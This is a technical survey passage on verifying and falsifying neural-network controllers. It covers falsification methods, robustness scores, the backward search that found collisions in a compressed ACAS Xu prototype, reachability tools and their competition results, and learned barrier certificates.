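In the lane-keeping model of *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (2023), the first seven steps of preview provide most of the benefit. Preview also reduces the control input the controller needs. In simulations for *Control Barrier Functions for Linear Continuous-Time Input-Delay Systems with Limited-Horizon Previewable Disturbances* (2024), a controller with unlimited preview kept the vehicle in its lane with its input limited to 0.09, whereas one without preview needed a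 limit of 0.18.

Preview helps in the same way when the controller is a neural network. In a lane-keeping case study, researchers treated the path that the car senses ahead as preview, used this preview to compute an invariant set, and turned the set into constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier then falsified three neural controllers within minutes. The method finds counterexamples even when a network normally drives as well as a conventional controller that plans several steps ahead. Using preview also reduced the number of false alarms.

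The same assumption can remove real alarms. If fog or a faulty camera hides the next bend, the car is in a situation that the verification did not cover. A developer who assumes preview therefore has to show that the sensors provide it.

### Errors in written properties

Some properties cover situations that rarely or never occur. φ₂ applies only when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, slightly above the speed of sound at sea level. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, so a violation of φ₂ would have little practical importance.

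In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that a property should cover only inputs that the network will meet in operation. These inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. A common substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, but this can exclude the rare situations that training missed, such as a front car that brakes hard. An invariant is a safer way to narrow the input set, because a controller that passes the check provably never leaves the invariant.

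Other properties have too short a horizon. Teuber and colleagues found that one advisory from a network for vertical collision avoidance leads to a near-collision six seconds later, so a five-second check that starts at that advisory would pass. Some failures take even longer to appear. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) distinguishes violations that follow a difficult start from those caused by a persistent disturbance. A short horizon can catch the first kind but may miss the second, which builds up over time.

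A rule can also be impossible for any controller to satisfy. Prebet and colleagues had to exclude start states in which a crash was already unavoidable. In lane keeping, a rule can be impossible to satisfy from every start state. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) models a car whose steering commands take effect after ten steps. With fewer than eight steps of preview, the largest invariant set is empty. No controller can then guarantee, from any start state, that the car will stay in its lane, so retraining a network that fails this rule would not help.

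For linear models like this one, a developer can test for the problem before training anything by computing the largest invariant set, which contains all the start states from which some controller can succeed. If the set is empty, the rule or the model has to change. The computation took 249 seconds with eight steps of preview.

Finally, a sensible rule can be mistranslated for the verifier. Properties in the standard format, VNN-LIB, must describe a violation for the verifier to search for, so the writer has to negate the rule by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a one-line property of an image classifier can fill a couple of thousand lines in this format, which makes mistakes hard to spot. The property must also use the network's units. For example, the highway network receives the distance to the front car divided by five times the maximum speed, so a limit in meters would describe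 the wrong situations.

Even the same action can have different meanings in the specification and the simulator. In the highway specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowers the target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s speeds up to 15 m/s when its controller selects "brake". A proof based on the specification would not apply to that car, so Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network whose actions matched the specification.

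## Searching for a first failure

Once the property and the model are written down, it makes sense to look for a failure before trying to prove the controller safe. A proof attempt on an unsafe controller can run for hours and end without a verdict, whereas one failing run shows that the controller is unsafe. Many verifiers work in this order. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that sample inputs or attack the network briefly before they attempt a proof.

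### Random runs and extreme inputs

Random simulation needs only a simulator, but even a large number of runs can miss whole kinds of situations. In one example from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that check physical systems, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and interpolates between them.

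*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) reports that uniformly random settings never broke this rule in ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each. Yet simply applying full throttle and no braking breaks it, with the car reaching 120.2. Random settings miss this because the first four throttle values must all be near their maximum while the first two brake values are near zero.

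One remedy that needs little computation is to sample only the two ends of each range. Only six settings affect the first 20 seconds, so this method should find a run that breaks the rule within about 2⁶ = 64 runs on average. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) start their searches this way in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*.

After that, each additional random run helps less, because making the bound on the failure probability ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs. Once the extra runs would take more effort than setting up a smarter search, it makes sense to switch to that search.

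### Turning a rule into a score

A *robustness score* measures how far a run stays from breaking the rule, so it can distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass, which a pass-or-fail test cannot. The score is positive if the run follows the rule and negative if the run breaks it.

Falsifiers usually compute the score from a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about how quantities change over time. In STL, "the gap stays above zero for the first five seconds" becomes G[0,5](gap > 0), where G stands for "globally". The score of a run is its smallest margin during that time:

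ρ = min gap(t), for t from 0 to 5.

The cruise controller from the previous section brakes fully at gaps of 50 meters or less. If a run starts at 50 meters with a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap after t seconds is 50 − 20t + 2.5t². The table also shows the same run with weaker brakes.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in meters, brakes of 5 m/s² | 50 | 32.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
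| Gap in meters, brakes of 3 m/s² | 50 | 31.5 | 16 | 3.5 | −6 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

A negative gap means the cars have collided. If the rule instead required a gap of more than 15 meters, the margin would be the gap minus 15, and the first run would score −5.

Longer rules combine such margins. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over time instead of the smallest, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins, and "not" reverses the margin's sign.

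Falsification is now a minimization problem. Suppose the brakes work normally and the search can vary the closing speed. At 20 m/s the score is 10, and at 22 m/s it is 1.6. Both runs pass, but the score is falling, so the search can try a higher speed next. At 23 m/s the score is −2.9, which is a crash. The same idea works for CartPole, where the score could be twelve degrees minus the pole's largest tilt. The successful runs with the lowest scores would be the ones that came closest to failing.

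The score can still mislead a search. It often has many local minima, and on some rules it barely changes. Two of the transmission rules that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' falsifier failed on concern gear changes. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 and doesn't guide the search. A rule can also combine quantities of very different sizes, and a margin of hundreds of engine revolutions can then hide a small but important change in road speed.

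When a search stalls, rewarding novelty as well as a low score can help. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a falsifier for systems with neural controllers. FalsifyAI uses local search to lower the score but also keeps inputs that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behavior the tests have exercised.

### Learning where to look

When each simulation takes seconds or minutes, a search can save time by fitting a faster model to the completed runs and using it to choose the next one. Two recent falsifiers do this in different ways.

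*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) introduces FlexiFal, which can use a decision tree to search for a failure. FlexiFal simulates random inputs and trains the tree to predict each run's robustness score. A leaf with a negative prediction marks a box of inputs where failures are likely. If there is no such leaf, FlexiFal takes the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. It then simulates random inputs from the chosen leaf's box and retrains the tree if none of them causes a failure.

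This method broke 33 of 37 benchmark rules. An alternative version trained a neural network to imitate the whole system and searched that network for failures. It broke 14 of the 24 rules it could express, so the gap between the two is smaller than the totals suggest. The tree usually needs more simulations than competing tools to find its first failure, but few extra simulations to find more. On a benchmark about keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground, it found one failure with 400 simulations and 50 failures with 500.

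Kötz and colleagues model the system's motion instead of its score. Their tool, FalConN, fits a differential equation to the recorded runs, using a small neural network for the unknown part. It simplifies the result into an explicit formula, then computes the input signal that should give the lowest score. If the real system passes on that input, FalConN adds the run to its data and repeats the process.

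The FalConN experiments use a magnet that a neural network keeps hovering at a changing target height. Two of the rules require the magnet to settle within roughly 3% or 4% of the target no more than two seconds after straying from it. Another rule describes how the magnet should move during the first three seconds. FReaK, an earlier tool, also learns a model of the system, but its model is linear. The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those searches.

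| Method | Simulations allowed | Settling, 3% | Settling, 4% | First three seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,500 | 10 (38.6) | 0 | 0 |
| FReaK | 1,500 | 10 (2.0) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (192.3) |
| FalConN | 10 | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.4) | 6 (4.8) |
| Language model | 100 | 1 (97.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |

FalConN found failures with very few simulations, but those that broke the settling rules are less alarming than they sound. It moved the target so often that the magnet never had time to settle. Before blaming the controller, a developer should ask whether these rules ought to apply while the target is still moving.

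The last row of the table comes from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who asked a language model to propose each input after showing it the rule, the names of the signals and up to ten earlier runs. The model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, is far behind today's strongest models, but it matched or beat the best tool from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 rules and broke six of them with its first proposal in every run.

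Meaningful names explain part of this success. On the transmission's speed rule, a smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average when it received only numbered inputs and scores, but 1.4 when it also received the rule and names such as "throttle" and "brake". But on the magnet's 3% rule, gpt-5-mini succeeded once in ten attempts, while random simulation succeeded every time. gpt-5-mini also took about 82 seconds per proposal on the transmission benchmark, so it only makes sense where simulations are slow.

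### Gradient attacks and solvers

All of these methods can treat the controller as a black box. A developer who has the network's weights can also use its gradient, which measures how a small change in each input would change the output. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If a change takes the input outside the admissible set X, the attack moves it back to the nearest point in X.

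On the one-unit controller f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.9), which is unsafe when its output exceeds 0.05, a gradient attack succeeds only if it starts where the unit is active. The gradient is 1 when x is above 0.9, so an attack that starts there reaches a failure, but below 0.9 the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. With random starts between 0 and 1, the attack succeeds from one start in ten, only twice the rate of plain random testing.

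Attacks therefore need many different starts, and even then they can miss failures. Ladner and colleagues include SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in which some networks contain planted failures that gradient attacks have trouble finding. It is meant to catch verifiers that wrongly report "safe" when no attack succeeds.

A solver can find failures that an attack misses, because it rules out whole sets of inputs. Some solvers can also stop early. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) explores a network's linear pieces one by one and can stop at the first piece that contains a failure. Exact methods that work layer by layer have to finish the whole computation before they can find a failure or prove that there is none.

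Neither gradient attacks nor solvers are always faster at finding a failure. In one of Kundu and colleagues' tests on a network that imitated two connected water tanks, a gradient attack took about 997 seconds and the solver nnenum took about 4 seconds. On their hardest navigation problem, the attack succeeded in five of ten attempts, while nnenum ran out of time. It is sensible to run a short attack from many starting points first, then run the solver with a fixed time limit.

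Both methods are harder to use for closed-loop rules. The attack needs a gradient through the dynamics as well as the network, and the solver needs a copy of the network for every step, so a long horizon calls for another approach.

### Backward from the collision

The earlier checks of the ACAS Xu networks covered single advisories and did not show whether the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft stay apart for all the speeds and approach angles the networks were meant to handle.

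They made the task as easy as possible for the networks. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed, receives a new advisory every second and follows it immediately and exactly. The sensors are perfect. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart and counts as a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

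Searching forward would mean covering every possible approach from 11.5 miles away in any direction. The collision zone is much smaller, so Bak and Tran started there and worked backward.

#### Rounding the state

The first part of their method is *state quantization*, which rounds the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them. For a given previous advisory, all states in a grid cell then get the same new advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The verifier doesn't need to analyze the network's layers, so the method works for a network of any size or type, but the rounded system behaves slightly differently from the original.

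The second part is an exact backward step. A state consists of eight numbers, the horizontal positions and velocities of both aircraft. While an advisory a is in force, the turn rate is constant, and one second of flight multiplies the state by a fixed matrix e^A, where A depends on a. Multiplying by e^(−A) reverses that second and maps a flat-sided set of states exactly to another flat-sided set, so approximation errors don't build up from step to step.

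The search repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set of states and the advisory a that led to it.
2. Undo one second of flight under a, which gives every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
3. List the grid cells that overlap this earlier set.
4. Run the networks on each cell, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before a. Keep only the cells where the network chooses a.
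5. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet out, the rounded system has a path from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, continue backward from the remaining cells.

If no cells remain, no permitted start leads to that set. To cover every possible collision, Bak and Tran placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided the collision states as follows:

| Quantity | Division | Number |
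| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of own aircraft | squares with 500-foot sides | 4 |
| Own speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | steps of 100 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | steps of 100 ft/s | 12 |
| Heading of own aircraft | steps of 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Last advisory | one of five | 5 |
| Vertical motion | level, or closing vertically | 2 |

This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

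The attempted proof failed because the search found a path to a collision, usually in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran simulated the same encounter with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

If the aircraft had missed each other, the next step would have been to halve the grid spacing and search again. Bak and Tran proved that repeated halving eventually leads either to a real failure of the original system or to a safety proof for the rounded one.

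#### Four collisions

The paper traces four failures of the original networks second by second:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens | Suspected cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft collide less than a minute later | The system's range is too short for such a slow aircraft |
| 114 | 1,100 | The own aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and the system turns it back | The advisory to turn |
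| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft are also closing vertically, and the system advises right turns until they collide | The right turns in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | After 86 seconds of weak left turns, the system switches to strong right, and the aircraft collide 16 seconds later | A jump in the angle that the network receives |

The second case is the most worrying, because there would have been no collision without the system. Developers often judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

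The third case only just counts. When the vertical separation runs out, the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

In the fourth case, the intruder is almost directly behind the own aircraft when the advisory changes. Its bearing moves from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The real change is only 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumps from about −π to about π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. It can't be the whole explanation, because the bearing also wraps around in the other three traces, in the opposite direction, and the advisory stays the same.

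#### What could be proved

Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the own aircraft limited to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and the grid spacing for positions and speeds halved. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed again, which led to the third collision in the table.

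The proof applies to the rounded system, not to the original networks. A developer could use it by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. The proof also checks the distance between the two aircraft only once a second. A fast aircraft and an oncoming intruder can approach each other at more than 2,000 ft/s, fast enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to the moments in between.

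#### Compared with random simulation

To test whether random simulation would have found these collisions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for level flight and another 100 batches with vertical motion.

| | Level flight | With vertical motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate failure rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
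| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, random runs | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In level flight, the slowest intruder in any collision found at random flew at 928 ft/s, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s. One sentence in the paper swaps the two aircraft, describing the typical random failure as a slow intruder meeting a fast own aircraft. By the paper's figures, the intruder averaged 998 ft/s in these failures and the own aircraft 133 ft/s.

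Random simulation would have been enough to reject the networks, since about 260,000 level encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. The backward search showed that the system can also fail when the own aircraft flies faster than 500 ft/s, a range that a developer who saw only the simulated collisions might have thought safe. It also proved the rounded system safe over a narrower range of speeds.

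The backward search worked well here because the collision zone is small, the state has few dimensions and the motion between decisions is linear. CartPole would be harder because its equations of motion are nonlinear, so a backward step could no longer be a single exact matrix multiplication.

#### Later work on the benchmark

Most later work has either returned to single decisions or used simpler networks. VNN-COMP 2026 still includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, all open-loop, and allows 116 seconds for each, though some originally took days. It also added two new sets of ACAS Xu problems. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network violates a single-decision property.

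Closed-loop research has largely moved to HCAS and VCAS, open-source networks for horizontal and vertical avoidance. Teuber and colleagues applied their unlimited-time method to VCAS. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses both as its test case and describes them as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. The networks that Bak and Tran studied also compress an early prototype, so the collisions in their study do not show that the current ACAS Xu system is unsafe.

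### When a search finds nothing

The meaning of an unsuccessful search depends on the method and on whether it finished:

| Search that found no failure | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| N independent random runs | The failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, for the distribution that the runs came from |
| Score minimization or gradient attack | No proof and no bound on the failure probability |
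| Solver that ran out of time | No verdict for the inputs it had not ruled out |
| Complete, sound solver that finished | No admissible input fails |
| Backward search that finished | The rounded system has no failure at the times checked |

The lowest score that minimization finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, though it is easy to mistake for a safety margin. If the search finds 0.4, the true minimum may well be negative. One of the transmission inputs that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe scores 0.42, but holding the throttle down a little longer lowers the score to −0.2.

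SobolBox, a tool entered in VNN-COMP 2026, can wrongly report that a network is safe. It samples the network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones and reports "safe" if none of them breaks the rule. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, since the network may produce more extreme outputs than the search found.

When a search finds no failures in a new controller, a developer can test the search by running it on a controller with known failures, such as an earlier version that crashed. If the search misses those failures, its clean result is little evidence that the new controller is safe. Finding them is some evidence that the search would also find similar failures in the new controller, but not that it would find different kinds.

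Even a correct statistical bound can be misleading. The 15,000 random runs of the transmission benchmark without a failure support a failure probability below about 1 in 5,000 for random pedal settings, but a driver who holds the accelerator down will break the rule every time.

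## Proving safety over many steps

A safety proof has to cover every permitted starting state, unlike a search for one failure. The most direct way is to compute how the whole set of these states evolves over time.

### Moving a set forward

At each step, the verifier bounds the network's output over the current set of states. It then applies the dynamics to the states and outputs together to get a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this until the horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden states, no run from the start set can fail within the horizon.

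The *reachable set* is the set of states that the closed loop can enter. Computing it exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics and network controllers, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the reachable set.

A tiny example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x + u, and the controller sets u = −0.5x. A ReLU network with two units can compute this:

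u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x).

The state starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. Every step halves x, so the system is safe.

Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each quantity. For x between −1 and 1, both units output values between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the ranges of x and u puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The same calculation for the second step gives −2.25 to 2.25, which crosses the limit, so the verifier reports a failure that does not exist.

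The error comes from the addition. The value 1.5 combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 when x is 1. A more precise analysis of the network alone would not help, because the range of u was already exact.

Splitting the start set helps little, because the width of each part still grows by half at every step. Splitting it into two parts delays the false alarm from step 2 to step 4, and splitting it into 100 delays it to step 14. A 200-step proof would need about 8 × 10³⁴ parts.

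### Keeping the link between state and action

The remedy is to express u in terms of x instead of giving it a separate range. Li and colleagues' verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a unit lies between −1 and 1, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5,

where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Using these lines for both units and then adding x gives

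(0.75 − 0.5a)x − 0.25 ≤ x + u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5a)x + 0.25.

The next state therefore lies within ±(1 − 0.5a), where a is the slope. Part of the x from the dynamics cancels against the x inside u, and this cancellation is lost if x and u are bounded separately. A slope of 0.5 gives ±0.75, and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer, ±0.5. The α in the verifier's name refers to a search for the best slopes.

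| Step | True set | Intervals | Lines with a = 0.5 | Lines with a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.563 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 | ±0.422 | ±0.125 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 | ±0.056 | ±0.001 |

Even the looser lines remove the false alarm. They give a bound 1.5 times the true one after one step and 58 times after ten, but the bound still shrinks, which is enough for the proof.

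### What each kind of set keeps

With several state variables, the set's shape also matters. If a car's position and speed are related, its possible states can form a thin diagonal strip. A box around the strip also includes many states outside it, and the next step moves those states forward too. Control engineers call the resulting growth of the set the *wrapping effect*. Verifiers limit it by describing the set in more detail.

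A *zonotope* consists of a center and several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Two variables that share a factor change together. In the example, x is a single factor e, and the network's output is −0.5e plus two small error terms with new factors. Their sum is 0.5e plus the same error terms, which again gives ±0.75.

A *star set* also has a center, vectors and factors, but the factors must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This lets the verifier cut the set exactly where a unit switches on or off. Cutting the example at x = 0 gives two pieces, and the next states are exactly 0 to 0.5 and −0.5 to 0. The number of pieces can grow quickly, so tools also offer an approximate version. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV, a star-set tool that can use the exact version to construct the complete set of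 inputs for which a network breaks a rule.

A *Taylor model* describes the current state as a polynomial in the start state, plus an interval that bounds the error. It suits nonlinear dynamics such as those of a swinging pendulum.

| Representation | What it keeps exact | Where error enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | The range of each variable | Steps that combine related variables |
| Zonotope | Linear steps, including links between variables | Units that may be on or off, and curved dynamics |
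| Star set | Linear steps, and ReLU units if the tool splits the set | Curved dynamics |
| Taylor model | Polynomial dependence on the start state, up to a chosen degree | Higher-degree terms and the network |

Many tools combine several of these. JuliaReach, for example, uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes for the network.

Some error remains at every step, so a controller that acts more often is harder to verify over the same length of time, even though acting more often usually improves control. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) address this problem by dividing the state space into cells and replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error bound. A standard tool can then analyze the controller and the physics together as if the controller acted continuously. They applied the method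 to an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

### What current tools can prove

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table covers three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, and gives the times of the fastest and slowest successful tool.

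| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Decisions | Result | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proof, 3 tools | 0.6–4.1 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proof, 3 tools | 0.5–3.2 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Proof, 3 tools | 3.2–7.2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Proof, 3 tools | 7.1–10.5 |
| Cart on a spring, reaching a target | 4 | 5 s | 10 | Proof, 3 tools | 0.1–7.1 |
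| Cart on a spring, staying in limits | 4 | 20 s | 20 | Proof, 3 tools | 2.9–66 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proof, 3 tools | 2.3–22 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proof, 2 tools | 135–412 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | Proof, 2 tools | 67–825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proof, 2 tools | 33–3,466 |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proof for a smaller start set, 1 tool | 227 |
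| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No verdict | – |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 0.4 s | 20 | Failure, 3 tools | 0.4–5.6 |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Failure, 3 tools | 1.9–6.8 |

The twelfth benchmark is vertical collision avoidance over ten one-second steps. If the pilot always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations, the aircraft stay apart when the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the tools found failures. Each verdict took less than half a second.

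The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that model, the single pendulum violates its safety requirement, although the other three tools prove it safe.

The CartPole proof covers 500 decisions, as many as in a full episode of the standard task. It also meets a demanding rule that the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds. But CORA proved this only after shrinking the start range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The task also differs from the standard one because the network sets the strength of the push, not only its direction.

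Most of the other start sets are small too. If the units are meters, the unicycle starts in a square 5 centimeters wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians.

A proof attempt can fail even if the controller is safe. In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs seemed stable, but its computed set of reachable states, in the report's words, "explodes over time". JuliaReach was also inconclusive at first, but proved the rule after the range of starting speeds was halved. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only when the ranges of six starting variables were each reduced a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA proved the property for the full starting set, so JuliaReach's initial failure was a false alarm.

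Tools usually handle such results by splitting the start set into parts. CROWN-Reach used 225 parts for the double pendulum and 1,024 for the quadrotor. For robot navigation, it needed 640 parts for a controller trained the standard way but only 25 for one trained on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds with the second controller. Training for verifiability can therefore matter more than the choice of tool.

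All of these networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand units. The quadrotor controller has three hidden layers of 64 units, and the docking controller has two of 256. Sasaki and colleagues also found that the tools' verdicts had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several benchmarks. The tools are improving on problems they could already solve, but long horizons and large sets of starting states remain difficult.

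One way to prove safety over more steps is to divide the task. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated racing car with a separate network for each of five kinds of track segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn. For each kind, they proved that the car gets from an entry region to an exit region without hitting a wall. They also proved that the car always passes from an exit region into the entry region of the next segment, whichever kind it is. Together, these proofs cover tracks of any length made from the five kinds of segment.

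### Proving one step that repeats

The same idea works for single steps. In the small example, the range from −1 to 1 can be cut into two halves. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0 and the next state between −0.5 and 1. By symmetry, the other half gives a next state between −1 and 0.5. Every next state is therefore between −1 and 1, so this range is an invariant.

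As in the cruise-control proof, that is enough to prove safety for unlimited time. Moving the same two halves forward step by step raised a false alarm at step 4 because errors built up. The induction avoids this by starting each step from the original range.

The difficulty is finding a suitable region. For the control envelopes described earlier, people derived it from the physics. A *barrier function* lets a computer search for it instead. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions on a function B of the state:

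- B is zero or negative at every start state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the motion of the system makes it decrease.

For the system to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from zero or below to a positive value, passing through zero, which the third condition rules out. This argument holds for any time horizon.

A barrier function does not show that the system gets anywhere. A *Lyapunov function* V does, because it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. Li and colleagues require

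V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

for some κ above zero. In the example, V = x² works with κ = 0.75, since halving x divides x² by four.

This inequality usually holds only near the target, within some region where V is below a limit ρ. That region can have a complicated shape, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore put a box around the region and check that, for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or the next state stays in the box and V shrinks as required. If this holds, every run that starts in the region converges to the target.

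### Learning a certificate

Nobody knows a suitable B or V for most systems, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. Training can only use sample states, and a function that meets the conditions at every sample may still violate them between samples. A verifier therefore checks the candidate over the whole state space. If it finds a state that violates a condition, researchers add that state to the training data and repeat the training and the check.

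Zhao and colleagues trained the controller and the barrier function together. In their running example, a car drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. The state consists of the car's distance from the path and its heading error. The controller has five hidden units and the barrier network has ten. They trained both on points from a grid of 65,536 states, then used a solver to check the three conditions.

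As with control envelopes, a counterexample here does not show that the controller is unsafe, because a different B might still prove it safe. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method that can falsify barrier functions made of ReLU units, which helps to discard bad candidates.

The training cycle can also fail to converge. Li and colleagues report that it typically needs a carefully designed starting network, and that the result may still be hard to verify. They instead include the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that training directly improves the worst case over a whole region. For a two-dimensional quadrotor model, this produced a controller and certificate that took a fifth of the time to verify.

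*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. At each training step, the method uses zonotopes to bound B over all start states and all unsafe states, and to bound its rate of change wherever B could be zero. The training loss measures how far these bounds are from meeting the conditions. Once the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate check is necessary.

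The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, which had two to nine state variables, from each of ten random starting networks. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a system with eight variables it took 1.0 second, whereas FOSSIL, a tool that uses the train-and-check cycle, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. On one system with only two variables, however, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19, which suggests that complicated dynamics can slow the method more than extra variables do.

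These figures do not apply to learned controllers, because none of the 13 systems contains a separate controller network. The verifier would have to bound the controller network as well as the barrier network, and the barrier networks here have only about ten hidden units.

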